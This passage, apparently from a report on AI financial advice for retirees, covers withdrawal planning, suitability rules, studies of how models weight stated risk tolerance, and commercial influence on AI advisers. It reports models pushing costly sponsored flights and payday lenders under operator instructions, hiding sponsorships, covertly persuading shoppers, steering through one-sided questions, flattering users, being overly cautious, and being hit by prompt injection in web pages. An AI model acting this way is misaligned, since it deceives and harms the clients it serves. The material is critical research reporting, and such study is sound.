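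A consistent error builds up. If the agent withdrew 4 percent of the current balance every year and the investments earned 2 percent above inflation, the balance would shrink by about 2 percent a year. After twenty years the couple's withdrawals would have fallen from $20,000 to about $13,350, with two thirds of their savings still unspent, though no single year's withdrawal would have looked unreasonable. Withdrawing too much is more dangerous. If the agent withdrew $30,000 a year instead of $25,600, perhaps because it kept overlooking a tax bill, the money would run out in the twenty-first year.

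The yearly review should therefore start from the couple's current circumstances and not just adjust last year's figure. Suppose they follow the 25-year plan, and after ten years they have $300,000 instead of the $329,000 they expected. Spreading it over the remaining 15 years gives about $23,300 a year, a cut of $2,300. But Denise, now 74, is healthy and may live to 95. Planning for 21 years instead of 15 lowers the figure to about $17,600. The change in life expectancy reduces their spending more than the poor returns do, and a review that looked only at the portfolio would miss it.

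The agent should ask about both spouses' health, any large expenses ahead, and whether they still want to leave money to anyone. It should confirm every account balance and compare their spending with the plan, since underspending matters too. It should also check the mix of stocks and bonds against the target and make sure they take any required distribution before the deadline.

Ordinary code should do the arithmetic with the same formula each year, so that the language model cannot introduce random changes. The model can then explain the result and show last year's assumptions next to this year's. If the new amount differs from the old one by more than a limit the couple have set, such as 5 percent, the agent should wait for their approval before changing the payments.

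## Suitability: fitting advice to the client

Two retirees with the same savings can need opposite advice on when to claim Social Security, whether to buy an annuity or how much to spend. Best-interest rules now include the older suitability standard, so brokers and insurance agents still have to learn about a client's needs, finances and willingness to take risk before they recommend anything.

### What an adviser has to find out

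The list of facts in Regulation Best Interest comes from an older suitability rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers. The European list comes from the MiFID II directive and a regulation that fills in its details.

| Rules | What the adviser has to learn | If the client withholds important facts |
|---|---|---|
| US brokers | Age, finances and needs, other investments, tax status, goals, experience, time horizon, need for cash, risk tolerance | The broker may recommend only if the known facts give a reasonable basis |
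| US state annuity rules | Much the same, plus income, debts, insurance needs, the source of the money and the intended use of the annuity | The client can still buy, but without a recommendation |
| EU investment firms | Knowledge and experience, income, assets, regular commitments, ability to bear losses, goals, holding period, attitude to risk, sustainability preferences | The firm must not recommend anything |

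The EU rules explicitly mention the client's ability to bear losses, or risk capacity. American advisers have to infer it from the client's income, savings, time horizon and need for cash. "Risk tolerance" usually means how much loss the client says she is willing to accept.

Questionnaires often concentrate on the client's willingness to take risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) describes a seven-question example that Charles Schwab published in 2024. Two questions cover when the client will need the money. The other five cover her investment knowledge, her willingness to take risk, which investments she has owned, how she would react to a loss, and which range of outcomes she prefers. A client could answer all seven without revealing whether she could still pay her rent after a crash. A firm may collect that information elsewhere, but it would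 not affect her score.

### A retiree who cannot afford the risk he wants

Walter, a hypothetical 72-year-old widower, rents his home and has $150,000 in savings. His Social Security falls $650 a month short of his bills, so he withdraws $7,800 a year. If his investments earn 2 percent above inflation, the money will last until he is 96. He has followed the stock market for forty years and says he is willing to take substantial risks.

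The client's answer about risk was sincere, but it didn't cover what he would have to give up if he lost money. An adviser who went by that answer alone might put 80 percent of the client's savings in stocks. If stocks fell by 40 percent and his other investments held their value, he would have $102,000 left. If that money then earned 2 percent a year, he would run out at 87. With 30 percent in stocks, he would have $132,000 after the same crash, enough to last until he was 92. Stocks might recover, but he would have to keep selling them at low prices to pay his rent, and he is unlikely to find work again.

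The riskier portfolio would probably earn more in an average year, so Walter might still choose it after seeing these figures. The adviser should record that as his decision rather than recommend it. An adviser should recommend no more risk than the client has the capacity to bear, and less if the client is unwilling to take that much. A widow whose pension covers all her bills could afford to keep most of her savings in stocks. If she would hate to see them fall, the adviser should tell her how much caution is likely to cost and then respect her choice.

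Capacity can also change within a few years. If Paul and Denise delay Social Security as planned, they will spend about $222,000 of their $500,000 over the next four years. They can't afford to lose much of that $222,000. Once Paul turns 70, their benefits will cover nearly all their spending, so they could take far more risk with what remains. An adviser who gives them one risk score and one stock percentage will miss this difference.

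### How much weight language models put on one answer

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether language models use all the facts they receive about a client. They created 1,000 synthetic clients aged 25 to 75 using Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the full range of each trait and keeps the traits nearly unrelated, so their effects are easier to separate. Four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

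The researchers then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted each allocation from the client's traits, and calculated how much each trait contributed to the prediction. They combined these contributions into a measure called feature concentration:

feature concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Each s is one trait's share of the total predictive weight, and k is the number of traits. If four traits contribute a quarter each, the result is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one contributes 88 percent and three others 4 percent each, the result is about 0.78. A value of 1 would mean a single trait determined the prediction.

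The table gives the weight of stated risk tolerance in each model's stock allocations. For GPT-4o, the weight was 0.78. The simpler model explained 88 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's allocations, so this weight probably reflects how GPT-4o chose them.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |
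| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |

Ross and Lo summarize risk tolerance's weight as 57 to 88 percent across most models, although it was slightly below that range for stocks in two of the four. GPT-5.4 weighted the clients' traits more evenly. When recommending how much cash to hold, it gave the most weight, 30 percent, to the client's liquid assets. GPT-4o gave risk tolerance 82 percent of the weight even for cash, though a retiree's need for cash depends mostly on her bills.

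Web search led all four models to spread clients' money more widely, but it made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients. In GPT-4o, feature concentration fell by 65 percent for cash. The researchers report that it rose by 16 percent for stocks, which is hard to reconcile with the lower weight on risk tolerance in the table.

Relying on risk tolerance is not always a mistake, since in the simplest portfolio theories differences in risk aversion fully explain how much each person should hold in stocks. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and judged their advice generally suitable. But the profiles differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience, so the test couldn't show whether a model would overlook that a client like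 Walter depends on his savings to pay the rent. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, which compares models' advice across 21 countries, reports that the models didn't account for a household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it.

The synthetic clients' traits vary independently, so some clients have combinations that are rare in real life, such as a low income and several million dollars in savings. A trait's measured importance also depends on how widely the researchers varied it. The 57 to 88 percent range is therefore a rough guide to how models would treat real retirees.

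### When the same client answers differently

Stated willingness to take risk is also an unstable basis for advice. In 2007 and 2009, the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances asked households which of four statements best described the financial risk they would take, from none to substantial. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times and found that 41 percent of these people chose a different statement the second time.

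The researchers then gave seven language models from five companies the age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and risk answer of 800 of these real households. Every model advised each household twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, with all other facts unchanged. When the answer changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the difference.

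Only 34 percent of people aged 60 and over changed their answers, compared with 53 percent of those under 40. But when an older person's answer did change, the recommended share in stocks still moved by 29 percentage points on average. For a retiree with $300,000, that is $87,000 moved into or out of stocks.

The models adjusted for age. In a separate test, clients rated their risk tolerance from 0 to 10. Among those who gave the highest rating, the models recommended an average of 55 percent in stocks to people aged 60 and over and 85 percent to people under 40. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of 100 clients with a rating of 0, whatever their age or wealth. That would leave a 66-year-old who expects to live to 95 with little chance of growing their savings.

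The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys and gave some people good reason to change their minds, but the average answer hardly moved. Bakshi and colleagues also used a study in Basel and Berlin that asked 171 people twice, six months apart and with no crisis in between, to rate their willingness to take financial risk from 0 to 10. More than a third changed their rating by at least two points. The models' advice changed by 11 to 18 percentage points on average, about as much as it had across all the American households.

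### How far advice should follow a changed answer

If an answer is partly noise, an adviser should not take a change in it at face value. Bakshi and colleagues apply a correction from the theory of psychological testing:

estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

Here x is the client's answer, and m is the answer predicted from her age, income and other facts. ρ is the reliability of the answer, calculated from the correlation between people's two answers. R² is the share of the variation in answers that those facts predict. In the American survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21.

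Suppose the variation in people's answers adds up to 100 units. At a reliability of 0.47, 47 units reflect real differences in attitude and 53 are noise. The other facts predict 21 of the 47, which leaves 26 units of attitude and 53 of noise. Dividing 26 by the remaining 79 gives a λ of 0.33, so an adviser should act on about a third of the gap between the client's answer and the predicted one.

The four statements can be numbered from 1 for no risk to 4 for substantial risk. A retired teacher's circumstances predict a 2, and she chose 2 two years ago. Today she chooses 3. The correction puts her attitude at 2 + 0.33 × (3 − 2), or 2.33. For people over 60, the models changed the stock share by about 25 percentage points per level, which would be $75,000 on savings of $300,000. The corrected answer would justify a change of about 8 percentage points, or $25,000.

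By this standard the models overreacted by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3, but that estimate treats every changed answer as noise. If the answers had a reliability of 0.8, higher than the researchers have seen for any single question, the factor would fall to between 1.1 and 1.5. The estimate also assumes that a model shows its full response to a client's attitude when the prompt describes such answers as very reliable. Five of the seven models gave the answer almost the same weight without that description.

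Correcting for errors in clients' answers about risk can also mean ignoring what they want. When the researchers warned the models that these answers were unreliable, the average share of stocks recommended to people who had refused all risk rose from 4 to 22 percent. This may help clients who ticked the wrong box, but it overrides the wishes of those who answered accurately.

### One clarifying question

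An adviser can often find out which of these has happened by asking. In the audit described above, the models could reply only with a number, so they couldn't ask the client anything. Bakshi and colleagues therefore ran another test with 200 of the households, giving the models the client's earlier answer and a new one that was one level higher or lower. In one version, the adviser then asked which statement described the client's current willingness to take risk, and whether any difference was deliberate, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. A scripted client replied either that she had picked the wrong statement or that she had changed her mind.

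| How the model advised | Change in stock share if the new answer was a mistake | Change in stock share if the client had changed her mind |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| With a warning that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| After the clarifying question | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning halved the response to both mistakes and real changes. The question nearly eliminated unwanted changes and preserved the full effect of the client's actual decision. Among people aged 60 and over, it cut the unwanted change from 28.6 points to 1.2. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well as a conversation, so the improvement came from the information rather than the exchange.

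Real clients will be harder to interpret than the scripted ones. The question offered uncertainty as a possible reason, and many retirees would probably give it, though no scripted client did. Some would also sincerely say that their attitude had changed when they were only reacting to a rising market. The adviser also needs an earlier answer for comparison, and a general chatbot may not have one.

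An adviser could ask a new client about risk in several ways and average the answers. By a standard formula, three questions as reliable as the one in the American survey would together have a reliability of 0.73. But the questions have to be good. When Bakshi and colleagues added three questions about specific investments to the Basel and Berlin profiles, the models recommended 6 to 12 points less in stocks, but for most models the advice became no steadier relative to the differences between clients.

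Walter could pass all these checks, because he really is willing to take risks. The adviser also needs to ask him which bills he would stop paying if his savings fell to $102,000.

### How human advisers compare

Human advisers often tailor their advice less than clients might expect. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) studied more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. Clients' traits, including risk tolerance, age, income and time horizon, explained only 13 percent of the variation in the share of their portfolios held in stocks. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32 percent. Swapping an adviser at the 25th percentile for one at the 75th changed a client's stock share by 20 percentage points.

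Similar clients might choose the same adviser, which could explain part of this result. But the adviser still mattered a great deal when the researchers followed clients who switched advisers. The strongest predictor of a client's portfolio was the adviser's own portfolio. This fits evidence from some of the same researchers that advisers make the same investment mistakes as their clients. Older clients also took substantially more risk than they would have in a target-date fund.

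These advisers did respond to risk tolerance. Their least tolerant clients had an average of 40 percent in risky assets, and their most tolerant had 80 percent. The language models' recommendations differed by 48 to 72 percentage points between risk-tolerance ratings of 0 and 10. The comparison is only rough, because the two scales are different and the Canadian figures describe what clients actually held.

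In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) had professional advisers and lay people recommend how much the same invented investors should put into risky assets. Both groups responded to the investors' traits broadly as portfolio theory recommends, but their own traits and portfolios also affected their advice. The professionals gave more weight than the lay people to the investors' traits, but also to their own income and risk aversion. In a 2026 paper that Bakshi and colleagues cite, Rumpf and colleagues added a language model to the comparison. The model responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as the human advisers did.

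So a human adviser's client may get a portfolio that reflects the adviser's taste, while a chatbot user may get one that reflects how she answered a single question. Changing provider may not solve the problem for either of them. In *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, the choice of model affected the advice more than the client's country did, much as the choice of adviser affected the Canadian portfolios.

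Models can also give advice that is too cautious. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most models in one study recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. Over 20 years, that caution could cost someone who invests £100,000 as much as £42,000, although fees erased much of the human advisers' advantage. Many retirees would lose less, because they will spend some of the money long before the 20 years are up.

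### What the rules should require of an AI adviser

These studies measure how much models recommend holding in stocks. They don't cover advice on when to claim Social Security or whether to buy an annuity. Those decisions depend more on facts such as both spouses' health and any plans for bequests, and an AI adviser should have to ask about these first. Before giving a retiree any investment advice, it should ask which bills depend on savings, how soon the client will need the money, and what spending she could cut after a loss. Clients' answers to some of these questions may be as inconsistent as their answers about risk. A woman might say one week that she expects to live to 80 and the next week say 90, and researchers could test how much this changes the advice she gets on when to claim Social Security.

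Requiring AI advisers to ask the questions is not enough, because the models in these studies often had the relevant facts and made little use of them. A firm should also have to show that its AI adviser changes its advice when an important fact changes, which auditors could check with the methods above. The firm should also show that irrelevant details, such as the gender labels that Choukhmane and colleagues added to otherwise identical prompts, don't change the advice. Regulators would need some say over the questions, since a firm could choose ones that lead toward its own products.

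The EU's ban on making recommendations without the necessary facts is a sensible model. When a client's message is incomplete, a chatbot should explain the general choices and ask for what is missing rather than simply refuse, and it should hold back a personal recommendation until it has the answers. The rule should be stricter for irreversible steps. American annuity rules let a client who withholds information buy without a recommendation, usually after signing a statement. An AI agent should not be able to sign that statement for the client.

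Rules also differ on whether advisers must record the reasons for their recommendations. State annuity rules require agents to do so, and EU firms must explain in writing how their advice suits the client. American brokers must keep the information they collect about a client, but Regulation Best Interest does not generally require them to document why they made each recommendation. All AI advisers that make personal recommendations should have to record their reasons.

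A language model's explanation is not a reliable record, because it can mention facts that had no effect on the advice. In *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, the models' explanations referred to local circumstances even though their advice was nearly the same in every country. A better record would list the facts the client gave, any clarifying question and her reply, and how the recommendation changed when the system ran again with one fact altered. Walter's record might show that he would have received the same advice if he had owned his home outright, which would suggest that the system had ignored his rent. These extra runs are cheap. Bakshi and colleagues paid about $98 for the 47,264 requests in their main audit and its checks, or roughly a fifth of a cent each. The client should also get a copy so that she can correct any mistakes before acting on the advice.

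## How commercial interests enter AI advice and how to keep them out

An AI adviser can ask a client the right questions and still recommend whatever earns its operator the most. Commercial influence can come through the operator's instructions, the tools that supply product lists, the choice of questions, the model's training, the web pages it reads, or the firm's own product range. Researchers have tested some of these routes far more than others, and mostly with ordinary consumer products.

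### Instructions from the operator

A company that runs an AI adviser usually gives the language model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that clients don't normally see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, used system prompts to make 23 models act as booking assistants for a travel site. The researchers encouraged the models to favor airlines that paid the site a commission, but left the decision to the models. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

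In another test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. Wu and colleagues instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model could easily have concluded that promoting them was never necessary, but of the ten models with reported results, only Claude 4.5 Opus behaved as if it had.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Recommended payday lenders | Hid the sponsorship of a flight it suggested unasked |
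|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 60% or more | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 60% or more | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 71% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 60% or more | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0–1% | 95–100% |

The last column comes from a test in which the user had already asked to book a different airline. Claude did best on the first two measures and worst on disclosure, while Grok did the opposite, so a firm can't assume that a model that does well on one test will do well on another. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

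*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, but the figure rose to 65 or 71 percent when a different language model classified the same answers. The open models promoted payday lending in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Software counted these answers by keyword, so a warning against payday loans would also have counted. The researchers estimated that this error rate was below 2 percent, but they checked only 30 replies, too few to support that estimate. The figures on hidden sponsorship are the least reliable, because the judging models often disagreed about what counted as disclosure.

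In the V + wC model of a human adviser, the temptation grows with the commission. GPT-3.5, the only model Maier and colleagues tested for this, hardly responded to the amount. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed how often it recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the recommendation rate by about 80 points. A cap on commissions might make operators less keen to write such instructions, but it would do little once the instructions were in place.

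Models in the original study also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64 percent) than to those who seemed poor (49 percent). Paul and Denise would have to mention their $500,000 to get useful advice. If they asked a brokerage's assistant how to get a lifetime income, it might describe two annuities accurately and give a sensible-sounding reason to prefer the one that earns the brokerage more, but they would not see the brokerage's instruction to favor it.

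### Persuasion that shoppers did not notice

These tests measured what models recommend, but recommendations matter only if people act on them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose a book to receive. They randomly chose a fifth of the books on offer to be sponsored and varied how people shopped. They used five leading language models in turn as the chatbot.

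| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

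Each shopper's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The detection score is the average of these scores.

Switching from search to chat made little difference when the descriptions stayed neutral, but instructing the AI to persuade shoppers made a very large difference. The labels and warning lowered the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still have a small benefit, because the researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points. The comparison is also imperfect because they ran the labeled version a few weeks after the unlabeled one. More than half of the shoppers who saw labels still chose a sponsored book. Labels on AI recommendations therefore seem to have the same weakness as disclosure by human advisers,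 whose clients often don't discount the advice enough.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but making the alternatives less appealing seems to have mattered more. Shoppers were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the others or described them flatly. An AI adviser could steer a client toward an indexed annuity in the same way without saying anything false. It might write three warm paragraphs about how the indexed annuity would suit her family, then give the immediate annuity one sentence and a warning that she could never get her money back.

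Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, which included the same Claude model that had mostly declined to push the expensive flight. A firm can apparently get persuasion from most models by explicitly asking for it, at least when the product is harmless.

### Rankings and tools

An AI adviser that needs current annuity prices has to call an outside tool, such as a quote service, whose owner may also have sponsors. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for advertising in tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. In November 2026 they found evidence of ads on only 0.57 percent of 101,363 servers open to anyone.

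Only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 ads that Pouryousef and colleagues found carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the links had hidden destinations. Many were affiliate links, which pay the tool's owner when someone buys. The language model receives the label, if there is one, but may leave it out of its answer. The researchers propose that tools mark each ad in a standard form, so that the client's app can display the label whatever the model writes.

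The census didn't cover the 159,724 servers that require a login, which probably host many financial tools. It also couldn't detect the simplest kind of bias, a list that leaves out companies that don't pay. A retiree who asked for annuity quotes might see five insurers and never learn that a sixth, which paid no referral fee, offered $50 a month more.

### The choice of questions

An adviser can also favor a product through the questions it asks. Suppose a client would score two annuities out of 10 on each of three features, and cares about some features more than others.

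| Feature | How much she cares | Immediate annuity | Indexed annuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income now | 60% | 9 | 4 |
| Chance of growth | 30% | 2 | 9 |
| Strength of the insurer | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| Weighted score | | 6.6 | 5.7 |

The immediate annuity suits her better. If the adviser asks whether she cares more about income or growth, she will say income and get the right recommendation. But if it asks whether she cares more about growth or the strength of the insurer, she will truthfully say growth, and the indexed annuity will look like the obvious choice. The question will seem reasonable to her, and the recommendation will follow from her answer.

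Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether the choice of question can steer recommendations toward a sponsored product, using invented shoppers and products. One language model wrote the question, a scripted shopper answered it honestly, and a separate step chose a product without information about which one had a sponsor. After neutral questions, the sponsored product was chosen in 40 percent of 40 cases. Telling the question-writing model that the platform would profit from one product did not change this share. Instructing it to ask about the sponsored product's best feature but not the rival's raised the share to 70 percent, which left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

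A judging model then read 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions and rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although five of the choices were clearly worse for her. When it instead assessed whether the question had covered the main trade-off, it flagged all 20. A reviewer therefore needs to check the questions as well as the final advice. The test was small and entirely artificial, and only an explicit instruction did any harm, so it doesn't show that any company does this.

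### Training and planted web pages

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If Paul says he wants to claim Social Security right away and the model agrees, he may rate the answer highly. His rating won't reflect that claiming early could leave his wife, Denise, with a smaller survivor's benefit 20 years later. A model trained on many such ratings may come to agree with people too readily, even if nobody at the company intended it.

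In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Training a model to keep people talking could have a similar effect. A retiree would see praise for her plan, few objections, and an offer to explore it further. OpenAI promises in *Ads in ChatGPT* not to optimize for time spent. That promise is useful, but people can approve of bad advice even in a short conversation.

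Sellers can influence an AI adviser without paying its developer by publishing many web pages that favor their products. Marketers offer this as a service called generative engine optimization. When Wealthfront paid bloggers for referrals without the required disclosures, for example, a chatbot that searched the web could have repeated their praise as independent opinion. A retiree might also see an answer that links to three review sites, all of which earn money from the same insurer. Some pages contain hidden commands for the model, an attack known as prompt injection. It is unknown how often these tactics distort retirement advice.

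### The firm's own products

A bank's AI adviser may have information only on the products the bank sells. A client who asks for the best annuity might then get the best of only three, all from the bank's insurance partner, even if the adviser compared them fairly. A firm may also profit from something that doesn't look like a product, as Schwab did from its robo-adviser clients' cash. Such a firm's AI adviser might describe a large cash holding as prudent without mentioning the firm's profit.

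General AI companies could face the same temptation if they sold financial services. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) allow the company to decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. Clients should therefore not assume that the ads they see cover the whole market.

### How far flights and books resemble annuities

The book shoppers had little to lose. The sponsored titles were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and books in the catalog cost about $7.40. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, people in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as everyone else. Clients may resist more when an adviser suggests putting $200,000 into an annuity. Buying an annuity also takes longer than choosing a book, and a client has time to consult someone else or cancel during the free-look period. Salvi and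 colleagues leave open whether their results extend to financial products.

Annuities are easier to push than flights or books in other ways. It is easy to see that one flight costs twice as much as another, but an indexed annuity has no single price to compare with an immediate annuity's payout. A reader can tell within a chapter that a book is dull, while an annuity buyer may take years to discover a mistake. The client may also have discussed her finances with the same chatbot for months, whereas the book study lasted one session. Real advertisers would target likely buyers instead of promoting products at random.

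High stakes don't seem to protect people from human sellers' incentives. Egan and colleagues found that commissions strongly influenced which variable annuities Americans bought with their own savings. AI advisers with the same incentives would probably affect what people buy too, though nobody has measured by how much.

A firm could profit from influencing even a few clients. The persuasive chatbots moved about 34 more shoppers in every 100 to sponsored books than the neutral ones did. Suppose an AI adviser moved only 3 clients in every 100 from an immediate annuity that pays a $4,000 commission to an indexed one that pays $14,000. The firm would earn an extra $30,000, or $300 for each of the 100 clients, compared with $240 a year from each for a $20 monthly subscription.

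### Advertising in ChatGPT in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google has shown ads with its AI-written search summaries on desktop since May 2025, as Maier and colleagues note. This matters for older people, who read such summaries more often than they use chatbots.

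ChatGPT shows labeled ads below its answers on the Free plan and a low-cost plan called Go. OpenAI says the ads run on separate systems and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the answers. By default, the chatbot has no access to the ads. The ad system chooses ads based partly on what the user is discussing and how much advertisers bid. It can also use past chats if the user leaves personalization on.

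Keeping this promise would rule out the kind of persuasion that worked so well in the book study. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit that found that ChatGPT's ads appeared below its answers, separate from the text. Outsiders can check where an ad appears much more easily than whether advertising revenue affects how a company trains its models.

Under its policy of November 20, 2026, OpenAI approves American financial advertisers case by case, in categories that include insurance, investing services and financial planning. The policy doesn't mention annuities, which could fall under insurance. In April, OpenAI ended its default block on ads in conversations about financial advice. It still excludes ads from conversations that involve serious financial hardship or a serious health condition, and it bans ads for gold bullion and debt settlement.

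Ads from the broker Robinhood and the comparison site BestMoney had appeared in ChatGPT by May, according to Marketing Brew's *OpenAI is allowing financial services brands into the ChatGPT ads pilot*. An OpenAI spokesperson later said the company wasn't widely placing ads in financial conversations, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*.

Under these rules, Paul and Denise could ask how to invest $500,000 and see a broker's ad below the answer. If they mentioned Paul's heart condition, the ad should disappear. Walter, who can't cover his rent without drawing on his savings, may or may not count as in serious hardship. An ad can also undercut good advice without changing it. For example, ChatGPT might correctly tell a couple to delay Social Security before buying an annuity, and an insurer's ad could appear directly below.

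Users can avoid ads by paying for a more expensive plan or by accepting lower limits on the Free plan. Someone who asks about retirement a few times a month may hardly notice the limits.

### Asking for a full comparison

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request. The table gives the average results for the ten open models.

| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended |
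|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| A request to act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| An order to disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% |
| An order to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| A request for a neutral table of all flights first, then the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The rate for the two OpenAI models fell from 53 percent to zero when the user asked for a table. For one of them, GPT-4o, a system prompt that put the customer's interests first lowered the rate only from 45 to 26 percent.

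The table may help less than the paper's title suggests, since telling a model to pick the cheapest flight worked almost as well without one. That makes the method harder to apply to retirement, because "cheapest" means little in a choice between an immediate annuity, an indexed annuity and keeping the money invested. A client can still use it to choose between immediate annuities, by asking for the highest monthly payment from an insurer with a good credit rating, for the same premium and survivor's benefit. The researchers didn't test whether any of these requests would stop a model from recommending payday lenders.

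A comparison for a retiree should also include options that nobody earns a commission on, such as delaying Social Security or doing nothing for a year. For each option, it could show the income at 70 and 85, how much cash the client could still withdraw, what a surviving spouse would get, and what the firm would earn. Few clients would know to ask for this, so an AI adviser should have to provide it before recommending a product. The list of products should come from a source that doesn't charge for inclusion, because the adviser can't compare annuities that are missing from its list.

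### Removing the reason to favor a product

A comparison works against a firm's incentives, whereas a change in how the firm earns its money can remove them.

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The client pays, and the firm takes no money from products | Instructions, rankings and questions that favor the best-paying product | Flattery to keep the subscription, planted web pages |
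| An employer pays | The same, at no direct cost to the client | The interests of the employer and the company that runs its plan |
| Ads stay separate from advice | Sponsors changing the answer | Ads that appear as the client decides |
| A full-market comparison comes first | Missing alternatives, bias toward the firm's own products | Misleading choices about what to compare |
| Clients can inspect the instructions | Secret orders to favor a product | Bias from training, tools and web pages |

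A ban on product revenue does the most to keep commercial interests out of AI advice, because it weakens the motive behind several of the ways they enter. It would have to cover every payment that depends on what the client buys or holds, including referral fees, affiliate income and profits on clients' cash. It would also have to cover sales without advice, unlike Britain's commission ban, which exempted annuities sold that way. Firms that sell only their own products would need a different rule, such as a requirement to tell clients when a rival's product would serve them better.

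Employers could buy an AI adviser in bulk for their workers and keep it available after they retire. But the company that runs a workplace plan usually earns more if savings stay in the plan or move into its own IRA, so it should not supply the adviser unless its pay is the same whatever the client does with the money. Employers also have little reason to keep paying for an adviser for people who left ten years ago.

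Publishing an AI adviser's instructions would help journalists and regulators more than clients, few of whom would read them. Published instructions can also falsely reassure readers, because even honest instructions don't guarantee honest advice. When Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both models generally recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases over 90 percent of the time.

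### Paying for good outcomes

A firm could also tie its fees to how well its clients do, but most measures of that are easy to game. Suppose an adviser receives 10 percent of any return above 4 percent a year and bears none of the losses. It would earn nothing by putting a client's $500,000 into something that reliably returns 4 percent. A portfolio that is equally likely to gain 24 percent or lose 16 percent also averages 4 percent, but it would pay the adviser $10,000 in good years, or $5,000 a year on average. The client would take far more risk and, after the fee, average $5,000 a year less. American law generally bars registered advisers from charging ordinary clients a share of their gains, partly for this reason.

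Making the adviser share losses equally would remove the reward for gambling, but most of its pay would still depend on luck. If an account's return typically differs from its benchmark by 5 percentage points in a year, distinguishing an improvement of half a point a year from chance would take about 400 years.

Tying an adviser's bonus to other measures can also distort its advice. An adviser rewarded for client satisfaction will tend to agree with its clients. If the bonus depends on clients' money lasting until they are 95, the adviser can earn it by keeping them from spending, and the overly cautious advice that GPT-5.2 gave would score very well. Rewarding a high guaranteed income would encourage the adviser to sell annuities to people who are seriously ill. An adviser could also improve almost any of these scores by turning away clients who are sick or poor.

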